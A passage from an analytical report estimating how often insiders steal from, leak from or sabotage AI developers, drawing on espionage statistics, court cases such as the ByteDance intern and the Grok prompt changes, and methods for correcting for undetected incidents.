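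More than 100 people had access to material from the flask. If Ivins was the sender, one theft among 100 people over the four years before the attacks would be a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 person-years. As with Twitter, this group was selected because a case occurred in it, so the figure is useless for planning. But leaving the case out because Ivins was never convicted could exclude the most harmful theft by anyone in this field.

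### Does selection lower the rate?

| Workforce | What counts | Count | Person-years | Per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943–1945 | Identified Soviet sources | 4 | 3,750 | 1.1 |
| Manhattan Project | Identified Soviet sources | About 10 | 240,000 | 0.04 |
| US clearance holders, 1947–2015 | Espionage and related crimes | 138 | 242 million | 0.0006 |
| Pathogen laboratories, 2004–2010 | Confirmed thefts | 0 | 70,000 | 0 |
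| Nuclear weapons staff, 1977 | Removals for any reason | Almost 5,000 | 119,000 | 42 |

Most of the person-years in the table are estimates. The rate for clearance holders is about 400 times lower than the rate at which Google dismissed staff for data misuse. That difference is a poor measure of how well the clearance system works, because espionage is a much narrower category than data misuse and PERSEREC requires much stronger evidence than a manager does. Alphabet's rate of convictions for trade-secret theft, 0.002 per 1,000, is a fairer comparison. It is only three or four times the rate for clearance holders, and that gap might have nothing to do with vetting, since the offences differ.

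Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would compare vetted and unvetted groups with equally valuable access. Herbig's figures allow a comparison between levels of vetting, because the government investigates applicants for Top Secret clearances more thoroughly than applicants for Secret ones. Of the 37 clearance holders who began spying after 1989, 26 had Top Secret access and 11 had Secret. In the 2010s about a third of clearance holders had Top Secret access. If that was true of the whole period, the rate of spying was nearly five times as high among Top Secret holders as among Secret holders.

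The extra vetting is very unlikely to have made people with Top Secret clearances less loyal. They have more to sell, foreign governments try harder to recruit them, and prosecutors care more when they betray something. The comparison suggests that differences in access can easily outweigh the effect of vetting. An AI developer that gives its most trusted researchers the widest access should not assume they are its lowest-risk group.

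Vetting at hiring can also do little about people who turn against their employer later. A 2013 study by the British government's protective security agency covered about 120 insider cases in British organisations. About 6% of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access, while roughly three-quarters had acted on their own initiative after joining. Someone else had recruited or exploited most of the others. The agency's successor, NPSA, still uses the finding in its guidance for employers, including *Understanding insider threats*, which describes staff whose loyalties changed after recruitment. Jaros and colleagues likewise write that people rarely join organisations intending to do harm.

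If the British share holds elsewhere, a perfect test for harmful intent on the day of hiring would prevent only about 6% of incidents, lowering a rate of 0.25 per 1,000 to 0.235. Vetting can prevent more if it also identifies people who are likely to develop that intent later, for example because they are deeply in debt. But the British study found that insiders' behaviour reflected a complex mix of life history and working conditions, and NPSA (2014) advised employers not to expect any single indicator to be reliable.

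The few who do join with a plan can cause far more than 6% of the damage. Ana Montes was a graduate student when a friend recruited her for Cuban intelligence in 1984. According to Herbig, the two travelled to Cuba the following year for training that included practice lie-detector tests. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, became its leading analyst on Cuba and passed secrets to Havana for 17 years. She pleaded guilty to espionage in 2002. A state that thinks an AI developer's work is important enough could likewise approach doctoral students before any company hires them.

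### Pay, beliefs and recruitment

Well-paid staff have less reason to sell secrets, and American espionage cases suggest how much that might help. Herbig assigned each offender a main motive. Money was the most common in all three periods, but its share fell from 64% of those who began in the 1980s to 37% of those who began since 1990. Divided loyalties, meaning commitment to another country or cause, accounted for 36% of the latter group, and disgruntlement for 15%. If high pay had prevented every case motivated mainly by money, there would have been a little over a third fewer offenders since 1990.

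The real effect would probably be smaller, because some people spy for money they do not need. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, wanted $50,000 to pay off his debts, but later said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. An engineer at an AI company may earn ten times the national average and still feel poor beside a colleague whose shares are worth $50 million. Xuechen Li had just sold about $7 million of xAI stock when, according to the company, he copied its files.

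A shared mission should also help. The Army's history of the Manhattan Project attributes the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to soldiers at the front, not to fear of punishment. Those motives were probably enough for nearly everyone at Los Alamos. Hall also wanted to defeat Germany, but he disagreed with his employer about who should have the bomb afterwards. AI developers recruit people who believe their technology could transform the world, and such people are likely to have strong views on who should control it. A researcher who decides that no single company should hold a powerful model has a motive to leak it that higher pay or appeals to the mission will not remove.

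*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that people could spy on AI projects out of nationalism or out of the belief, common among programmers, that software should be open to everyone. It also predicts that money will matter more than it did at Los Alamos, because AI research takes place mostly in private companies, where the penalties for spying are lower. The cases at technology companies so far fit a financial motive better than an ideological one.

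Fast growth makes it harder to select people carefully. More than four in five of OpenAI's staff in March 2026 had joined since November 2023, so few of them can have had long-standing colleagues there who would notice a change in their behaviour. The Manhattan Project also hired in a rush, but Soviet sympathies were unusually common among scientists at the time, so there is no good estimate of how much the rushed hiring raised its rate of insider incidents.

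Of the 66 Americans since 1990 whose route into spying Herbig could establish, 39 volunteered, 16 were recruited directly by foreign intelligence services, and 11 were recruited by friends or relatives. A recruit may not know who he is working for. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secret documents to Tai-Shen Kuo, a businessman who had paid for his gambling trips and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed the material was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. Both men pleaded guilty in 2008. A researcher at an AI company could make the same mistake with an investor who seems to represent a friendly start-up.

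Excluding everyone with ties to a rival country would be a poor policy. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, after unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns against xenophobic bias and adds that strict background checks could weaken the more careful AI developers, because their competitors would hire the people they rejected.

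The political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan studied insiders at places such as nuclear sites, casinos and military bases. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), they warn managers above all against assuming that serious insider problems do not happen in their own organisation, and also against relying on background checks, since people who passed every check have gone on to steal nuclear material. One of their examples is the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, whom two of her Sikh bodyguards shot dead in 1984. Officials had wanted to remove Sikh guards after the army stormed the Sikhs' holiest temple that June, but she reportedly insisted on keeping them. Nearly all Sikhs were no danger to her, but she made the mistake of letting her safety depend on the loyalty of every armed guard near her. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it lets any researcher copy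 the model weights alone, however well it has vetted them.

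## Sabotage

Analysts should estimate the rates of sabotage and theft separately, because the motives and the evidence differ. A thief usually wants to keep or sell what he takes, so he stays quiet and often has already arranged his next job. A saboteur gains little from the damage itself but is more often angry, and he tends to act when he is losing his job or has just lost it. A stolen file can turn up at a competitor or in a start-up's pitch to investors, which is how Google learned what Linwei Ding was doing, but a damaged training run leaves traces only inside the company that owns it.

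### Tian Keyu at ByteDance

The best-known case at an AI developer took place at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Tian Keyu was an intern on its advertising technology team. In a November 2024 memo, ByteDance told staff that he had been unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that in June and July he had altered code to disrupt the training of a research project's models (Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The company dismissed him in August and informed his university.

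The story became public in October 2024, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, the main chips used in training, and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed the misconduct but called the reports exaggerated, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company said the interference had affected only one research project, and none of its commercial services or large models. Assuming a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, 8,000 of them would have to do useless work for about a month to waste even $11.5 million.

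ByteDance sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern for so much was unusual in China. A company has reason to play down such damage in public and to claim as much as it can in court, so $1.1 million is probably near the top of the plausible range for the damage. People at ByteDance said it sued because Tian would not admit what he had done. He had blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

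The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract, about 6% of what ByteDance wanted, and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and reported in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong but described it as a vigilante act. His account is milder than ByteDance's, but in both he deliberately interfered with work he had no right to touch, so the case counts as one act of sabotage.

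Tian was also an unusually able researcher. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, he had spent three years at ByteDance and was first author of one of the best papers of 2024 at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his start-up. A developer that selects staff for research ability can't assume that it has screened out people who would sabotage its work, or that fear of a lawsuit will stop them.

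### The deletion of 89 terabytes

A second Chinese case led to a prison sentence. In August 2026 China's national prosecutors described what they called Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. The defendant, an engineer surnamed Wang, worked for a company that used AI to make short dramas and games. In summer 2024 the company told his department three times to move its files off a group of servers and said that the department would then lose its right to use the servers. On 3 September Wang logged in anyway with his old password and ordered the system to delete the games department's files.

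Maintenance staff noticed the deletion 17 hours later. By then 89 terabytes were gone, including training data and models the company had developed itself, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had promised to run another man's model on the company's computers, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. More than a month later, he messaged the man that he would dare to do it again. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

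Wang doesn't fit the usual picture of a saboteur because he had no known grievance, so an analyst who looked only for revenge would leave him out. He wanted free computing power, like the researchers who mined bitcoin on supercomputers, and he destroyed colleagues' work because it was in the way.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt, or standing instructions, of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok began to answer unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and users noticed the same day. xAI reversed the change and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised additional checks and published Grok's prompts, but did not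 say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, The Decoder (2025) reported. On that occasion the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because the employee thought it would help.

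The May change fits the definition of sabotage if xAI's account is right, since somebody deliberately altered a product, evaded a control and embarrassed the company. The motive is unknown. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, so the person may have wanted to please him. The only evidence that the change was unauthorised comes from xAI, which would rather blame an unnamed employee than admit that a manager had approved it. The February change is a weaker candidate, because an employee who skips a step while trying to improve a product has not betrayed anyone.

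The most defensible choice is to count the May change as alleged sabotage and list the February change separately. The crude rate for AI developers, which included the May change but not the February one, was 0.12 alleged incidents per 1,000 person-years. Including both would raise it to 0.15, and excluding both would lower it to 0.10.

### What CERT found about saboteurs

The fullest description of computer saboteurs comes from a 2005 study by the US Secret Service and CERT, the Carnegie Mellon centre whose collection of court cases cannot be used to calculate a rate. The study covered 49 incidents at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. Of the insiders, 86% had technical jobs. A particular event, usually at work, triggered 92% of the incidents, and in 47% that event was the end of the insider's employment. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%.

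CERT's later analysis of about 1,100 insiders found far less disgruntlement, but it relied mostly on court records and included fraud and theft, where grievances are less common. The 2005 study was designed to identify what had happened before each attack.

Both samples include only people who were caught, which may exaggerate the role of anger. A dismissed administrator is the first suspect when servers fail the next morning, but an engineer with no known grievance who quietly damages a dataset is much less likely to appear in a court file.

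In the 2005 study, 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation when they attacked it, so a count limited to current employees would miss most of them. For sabotage, it makes sense to include former staff who get in through an account or password that the company gave them and forgot to cancel, because the company's trust in them still made the attack possible. Paige Thompson, the former Amazon employee, would still be an outsider under this rule.

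Because so many attacks follow dismissals, the risk of sabotage rises in years when a developer dismisses more people. Suppose that half of a developer's expected sabotage comes from people it has dismissed, and that it normally dismisses 2% of its staff a year. If it dismisses 10% in one year, the half linked to dismissals grows fivefold and the other half stays the same, so the expected number of incidents triples. An average rate per person-year will therefore be too low for a year of layoffs.

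### Davis Lu and the Akhter brothers

Two recent American prosecutions closely match CERT's description. Davis Lu was a software developer at a power-management company in Ohio, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identified from local reporting as Eaton. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and stopped colleagues from logging in. He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. It went off that September, when Eaton put him on leave, and affected thousands of users.

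Prosecutors charged Lu in April 2021. In March 2025, more than five years after the sabotage, a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers. That August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison (US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*). Officials put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. On 18 February 2025, Opexus fired both in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record. It cut off Sohaib's access but forgot Muneeb's, according to Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. Within six minutes, Muneeb had locked other users out of a database and begun to delete it. About 96 government databases were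 deleted over the next few hours. Sims reports that Muneeb also took 1,805 files belonging to the agency that handles employment discrimination complaints, so the case involves theft as well as sabotage.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, but has since tried to withdraw the plea. In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing a firearm (US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*). The court had planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

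The brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to computer crimes that included conspiring to break into a government system. Opexus checked their backgrounds before hiring them but missed the guilty pleas. Better vetting would have kept them out, which is not true of most insiders on record. Closing one more account before the meeting would also have prevented the deletions.

### Prosecutions per million technical workers

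Nobody appears to publish a count of Americans prosecuted for sabotaging their employers' computers. The two cases above give a minimum. About 5 million Americans work in computing and mathematical jobs, which comes to 25 million person-years from 2021 to 2025, the period in which prosecutors charged all three men:

3 people ÷ 25 million person-years = 0.12 per million person-years

This is 0.00012 cases per 1,000 staff a year, and at that rate a developer with 3,000 staff would expect one case about every 2,800 years. The figure is useful only as a lower bound, because it leaves out every other prosecution in those five years, and a careful search of court records would certainly find some. It also leaves out cases where companies restored their files from a backup and told no one.

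Convictions reported by the Justice Department's computer-crime section give some idea of how far a better search could raise the figure. The section says it has convicted more than 180 people of computer and intellectual-property crimes since 2020. If all of them had been insider saboteurs, the rate over those six years and four months would be about 6 per million. Many were outside hackers or other offenders, so the rate from the section's own cases must be much lower. But local federal prosecutors also bring cases without the section's help, so the national rate could be higher than 6 per million.

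### The Doel 4 reactor

Physical sabotage by insiders can be costly and impossible to solve. On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine of its fourth reactor. The valve lets operators empty the oil into a reserve tank if there is a fire, but nobody had ordered it opened. The turbine, which is outside the nuclear part of the plant, was badly damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. Belgium's nuclear regulators thought a worker had probably done it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014).

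The reactor restarted on 19 December, after four and a half months and the work of 600 people. An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million (VRT NWS, *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*), but the later figure was more than €100 million (The Brussels Times, *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*). Investigators considered terrorism, and published a composite portrait of a suspect more than five years after the sabotage. The investigation ended inconclusively after seven years. In *Doel 4*, the operator, Electrabel, regrets that nobody could identify the culprit and lists additional cameras among its new security measures.

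No culprit has been identified, so even insider involvement is an inference, though a strong one, because few outsiders could have reached the valve or known what it did. A count of convictions would not include the case.

There seems to be no published count of such events per plant-year. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that Doel was the only case in the world from 2014 to 2023. About 440 reactors over ten years give 4,400 reactor-years, and perhaps 700 workers per reactor give about 3 million person-years. The rate is then one act per 4,400 reactor-years, or 0.0003 per 1,000 person-years. This estimate is as weak as the prosecution figure, because the period starts with the year of the known case and plants may have recorded other tampering as accidents.

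### Damage that looks like a fault

At Doel the operators knew within hours that someone had interfered, because the valve could not have opened by itself. An AI developer may never realize that someone has sabotaged a training run, because large runs often fail for innocent reasons. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers traced most of them to faulty hardware. Developers usually just restart from the last saved copy, which is reasonable because the run would never finish if they fully investigated every failure.

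An insider who caused a few more failures would be hard to notice. If interruptions occur independently and average 419 over such a period, the number typically varies by about 20 (the square root of 419) from one period to the next, so ten extra failures would be well within that variation.

Datasets also contain accidental errors. In 2021 researchers at MIT and Amazon estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test datasets were wrong. Someone who corrupted another 0.1% of the labels would add one error for every 33 already there. A reviewer who found one of the new errors would probably assume it was an annotator's mistake and correct it.

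Sabotage is hardest to recognise when it makes a model only slightly worse. Nobody knows exactly how good the model would otherwise have been, and retraining it to find out could cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers would first suspect the training method, the mix of data or bad luck, which are nearly always the real cause.

According to press accounts of the ByteDance case, the models' results swung up and down, and the engineers responsible for the training platform could not find the cause. ByteDance has not confirmed this detail. If the accounts are accurate, repeated interference was mistaken for an ordinary fault for some time, and a single act might never have been recognized as sabotage.

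People can also suspect sabotage when there is none. The US Army investigated about 200 suspected cases of sabotage on the Manhattan Project. When the first machines failed at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, former FBI agents looked for sabotage but found no evidence of it. A developer that treated every unexplained failure as a possible attack would mostly investigate faulty chips and innocent employees.

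A clean record is therefore weak evidence that no sabotage has happened. If the true rate at the five developers in the crude estimate were 0.1 acts per 1,000 person-years, their 48,200 person-years would include 4.8 acts on average. The chance of a clean record would be less than 1% if companies noticed every act, but 79% if they noticed only one in 20.

### How sabotage compares with theft

Recorded sabotage and theft can be compared where one source counts both:

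| Source | Sabotage | Theft or spying | Sabotage per theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT's early court cases | 54 | 40 | 1.4 |
| Five AI developers, without the Grok changes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Five AI developers, with both Grok changes | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Manhattan Project, suspected cases | About 200 | About 100 | 2 |

The three thefts at the five AI developers are the alleged copying by Xuechen Li and by a second xAI engineer, and the recordings that prosecutors attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan. Including other companies would add Ding to the thefts and Tian and Wang to the sabotage cases, making four of each.

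The Manhattan Project's ratio deserves the least weight because investigators confirmed spying but seem to have confirmed little or no sabotage. CERT's ratio is probably too high for AI developers. Its cases came from ordinary companies, many of which had computers worth attacking but few valuable secrets, and a deleted database is easier to notice than a copied file.

The evidence supports a rate of noticed sabotage anywhere from well below the rate of theft to about 1.4 times it. Three thefts in 48,200 person-years is 0.06 per 1,000 person-years, so the top of the range is a little over 0.08, or about one noticed act every four years at a developer with 3,000 staff. Most of the acts behind that figure are easy to notice, such as deleted files and a chatbot that suddenly changes the subject. Known cases of quiet damage to a model or dataset are too few to set any upper limit on its rate.

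## Allowing for incidents that are never found

Recorded rates of insider theft, leaks and sabotage are too low because companies discover only some incidents. Dividing the recorded rate by the share of incidents discovered corrects for this. For example, if a developer records 0.1 incidents per 1,000 person-years and discovers a quarter of all incidents, the actual rate is 0.4 per 1,000 person-years. That share is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it directly.

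### How cases drop out of the record

Suppose a researcher takes a training method to a competitor. If he memorises it, he leaves no trace on any computer. If he copies a file, a log records the copy, but somebody has to read the log, and it may show only an account shared by 40 people. If the company does identify him, it may accept his resignation and a promise to delete everything. If it goes to the police, prosecutors may decide they can't prove that the method was a trade secret.

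The shares in this table are assumptions, except that the fourth has some support from a survey:

| Step | Share that gets through | Left of 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The act leaves a trace | 60% | 600 |
| Someone notices it | 50% | 300 |
| The company identifies the culprit | 50% | 150 |
| The company calls the police or takes legal action | 25% | 38 |
| Prosecutors bring charges | 50% | 19 |

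The detection share depends on which record the analyst uses. Here it is 15% for dismissals, which require only the first three steps, and 1.9% for prosecutions. Dividing Google's dismissal rate by the share for prosecutions would give a rate about eight times too high.

The 25% comes from the 2014 edition of the cybercrime survey that CERT and the US Secret Service ran with *CSO* magazine. Organisations said they had handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without police or legal action. Common reasons were that the damage was too small, there was too little evidence or nobody could identify the culprit.

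Government figures on leaks roughly indicate how often investigators identify a suspect. Aftergood (2010), in *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years*, reports that American intelligence agencies referred 183 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, about 8 for every 100 leaks referred. When the FBI reported to Congress, prosecutors had charged none of them. Prosecutors later indicted Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official who was presumably one of the 14, and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour.

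Leaks to the press are among the easiest incidents to notice, but the culprit is hard to find. The FBI told Congress that most leak referrals contained too little information to start an investigation, and that the most common gap was an incomplete list of the people with authorised access. An AI developer that keeps a complete list of who can access its model weights therefore has a better chance of finding whoever leaks them.

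The detection share also changes with the effort put into finding and reporting incidents. Agencies referred an average of 39 leaks a year under President Obama and 104 a year early in Trump's first term, according to Euronews (2019). The actual number of leaks may have grown, but the recorded rate would also have risen 2.7 times if that number had stayed the same and agencies had reported more of them.

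Estimates also need a different detection share for each kind of act, because disruption is far more noticeable than theft, as Schneier (2005) pointed out in *Insider Threats*. CERT's early court cases included 1.4 acts of sabotage for every theft. If companies noticed 80% of sabotage and only 20% of theft, the actual ratio would be 0.35 acts of sabotage for every theft, making theft nearly three times as common.

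### What the Soviet cables revealed

Occasionally evidence from an adversary shows how much investigators missed. The best example is Venona, which decrypted the Soviet cables that exposed Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Its codebreakers translated about 3,000 messages from the 1940s, and investigators did not identify Fuchs until summer 1949. Before then, a count of known spies at Los Alamos would apparently have been zero. Dividing that count by the share of spies detected would still give zero, so this correction doesn't help when no incidents are known.

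Venona also shows that even good evidence leaves gaps. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, the messages mention several hundred people in the United States whom Soviet intelligence claimed as assets or contacts, and investigators never identified many of them. Most of the unidentified cover names in the KGB's New York messages appear three times or fewer. Codebreakers could read 49% of the messages the New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% from 1942. An agent active mainly in 1942 had a good chance of never appearing in the decrypted messages.

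One of the unidentified people was an atomic spy with the cover name PERS. In 2009 the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev used notes from KGB archives to identify him as Russell McNutt, an engineer who had helped design a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. That was more than 60 years after he spied, and he had died the year before.

A count of cover names would be a poor estimate of the number of spies, however. The KGB also gave cover names to President Roosevelt and the city of San Francisco, and it sometimes used the same name for different people. Its officers had an incentive to exaggerate their contacts when reporting to Moscow.

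Officials could have found some of the missed cases. In *Venona*, a collection of Venona documents edited for the NSA and the CIA, Benson and Warner (1996) write that at least three defectors from Soviet intelligence were in the United States by about 1940. They argue that these men could have provided fairly current information if officials had questioned them in depth and protected them.

Moscow also had sources close to the codebreakers. Bill Weisband, a Russian linguist who had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934, worked in their Russian section from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, regularly received summaries of the translations. A developer also can't assume that all its security staff are loyal, and an insider among them could help others avoid detection.

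### Estimating the total from two lists

If two people compile lists of incidents independently, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Biologists count fish the same way, by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch have tags.

Suppose one list has 20 cases and another has 15, with five cases on both. The first list includes five of the 15 cases on the second, or a third. If it also includes a third of all cases, there must be 60:

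20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two lists together contain 30 different cases, so about 30 are missing and the combined detection share is 50%. The estimated total of about 60 cases is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 75 with four shared cases and 50 with six.

The method usually underestimates the number of insider incidents because the same conspicuous cases tend to appear on every list. Suppose there were 130 incidents, 30 conspicuous and 100 quiet. One list contains half of the conspicuous cases and 5% of the quiet ones, for a total of 20. The other contains a third of the conspicuous cases and 5% of the quiet ones, for a total of 15. About five cases would appear on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula would again give about 60, less than half the true number.

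Lists of incidents at AI developers probably have this fault. Reporters find cases by reading court filings, so newspaper and court lists are not independent. The opposite error is also possible. Companies rarely sue employees they have quietly settled with, so a list of settlements and a list of lawsuits would hardly overlap. If the two lists shared only one case, the formula would give 300.

The evidence on Soviet spies has the first problem. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for the KGB, went to the FBI in 1945 and named government employees who had passed documents to the Soviets. According to the NSA's history, the Venona messages confirmed much of what she said. But her information and the readable messages both mainly concerned the KGB. In 1940 Soviet military intelligence sent about 992 messages from New York, three times as many as the KGB, and nobody could read either service's messages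 from that year. Agents of military intelligence were therefore more likely to be missing from both sources.

A company could estimate the share of file thefts it detects by asking a few trusted employees to copy decoy files by different methods, without warning the people who review the logs. If the reviewers notice six of 20 attempts, the share is about 30%. A real insider would probably be more careful, so this figure is best treated as an upper limit.

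### How long insiders stay hidden

For people who spied on the United States government, Herbig recorded how long each was active:

| Espionage began | Caught before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening. Some of the fall is due to when the study ended, because nobody who began after 2010 could have spied for five years by 2015. The table also omits everyone the authorities had not yet caught. Herbig's study could not include Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador who had worked secretly for Cuba for more than 40 years when the FBI arrested him in December 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year.

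If the shortest careers lasted six months on average, the middle group three years and the longest ten years, the overall average would be about 2.9 years for spies who began since 1990 and 4.8 years for those who began before 1980. In the more recent group, the 18% who spied for at least five years would account for about 62% of all the time spent spying, so most of the spies active at any given moment would be long-term ones.

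Thefts from technology companies seem to come to light sooner. Linwei Ding's copying at Google stayed hidden for about 19 months, Weibao Wang's alleged copying at Apple for about 21 months and Xuechen Li's at xAI for a little over two weeks. These are also only the cases that somebody found, and companies can't report how long undetected ones have lasted.

Multiplying these durations by the number of new insiders a year gives the average number active at one time, provided the insiders keep their access while they stay hidden. At 0.1 incidents per 1,000 person-years, a developer with 5,000 staff gains a new insider every two years. If each stays hidden for four years, two are active at any one time on average.

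### Are there Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" China already had spies at both companies, but he named nobody (NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*). Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he rejected any "witch hunt" and said colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke. According to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, Coxon gave no evidence, and Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

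The formulas show what rate the claim requires. A 90% chance of at least one hidden insider means that 1 − exp(−N) = 0.9, where N is the expected number, so N is 2.3. For one company with 5,000 staff and spies who stay hidden for four years,

2.3 ÷ (5,000 × 4) = 0.000115, or 0.115 per 1,000 person-years.

That is close to the crude rate of 0.12 for alleged incidents at AI developers. But the 0.12 covers theft, leaks and sabotage of every kind, and none of those cases has been proven to be spying for China. The required rate is about 200 times the recorded rate of espionage among Americans with security clearances, but a tenth of the rate at Los Alamos.

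The calculation also assumes that the company had 5,000 staff throughout the four years, or 20,000 person-years. OpenAI has accumulated about half that since January 2023, roughly 10,100 person-years, and Anthropic about 6,200. For a 90% chance that the two companies each have at least one spy, the rate would have to be about 0.4 per 1,000 person-years, even if every spy who started since January 2023 is still there. That is as high as the rate at Los Alamos when the denominator includes the soldiers, builders and service workers.

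A rate that high is possible, because a determined intelligence service recruits deliberately. If China made 20 serious attempts to recruit a spy at one company and each had an 11% chance of success, it would have a 90% chance of getting at least one, however many people the company employed. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many attempts it has made or how often they succeed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said in March 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained some sensitive information from AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. His view adds little to Coxon's unless he had separate evidence, since both men worked at Anthropic and may have heard the same suspicions. Coxon's 90% is best treated as an informed person's opinion. The recorded rates don't rule it out, but they don't support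 that much confidence.

### Does one arrest mean six more insiders?

Randy Watt, a security consultant who runs a firm that sells threat assessments, said after the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there" (Mint). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

If six insiders escape for every one caught, the detection share is one in seven, or 14%. Multiplying the crude rate of 0.12 incidents per 1,000 person-years by seven gives 0.84, or about 2.5 incidents a year at a developer with 3,000 staff.

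Watt's remark could also be true if companies eventually caught every insider. If one new insider started each year and the company caught each one after six years, it would catch one person a year and have about six still active, even though its detection share was 100%. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what period Watt meant and whether the other six were at OpenAI or somewhere else.

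An arrest is a reason to expect more undetected insiders only if it raises a company's estimate of the underlying rate of incidents, or if the person arrested had accomplices. Suppose a company has an average of 0.7 incidents a year, independent of one another, and catches one in seven. It catches 0.1 a year on average and misses 0.6. In a year when it catches someone, it still misses 0.6 on average.

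### The danger of an arbitrary multiplier

The estimated rate of incidents can support any conclusion if the detection share is chosen freely. The rate of proved or admitted incidents at AI developers is 0.021 per 1,000 person-years. Assuming that 10% of incidents are detected raises the rate to 0.21, and assuming 0.1% raises it to 21, or 63 incidents a year among 3,000 staff. If 80% of cases passed each of the five steps in the earlier table, a third of incidents would end in charges instead of one in 53.

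People can also keep believing in hidden spies even when every search for them fails. In the 1960s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, accepted a Soviet defector's claim that Moscow had a spy inside the agency. His staff investigated dozens of officers without proving that any was the spy. The search ruined several careers, and the government later compensated some of the officers.

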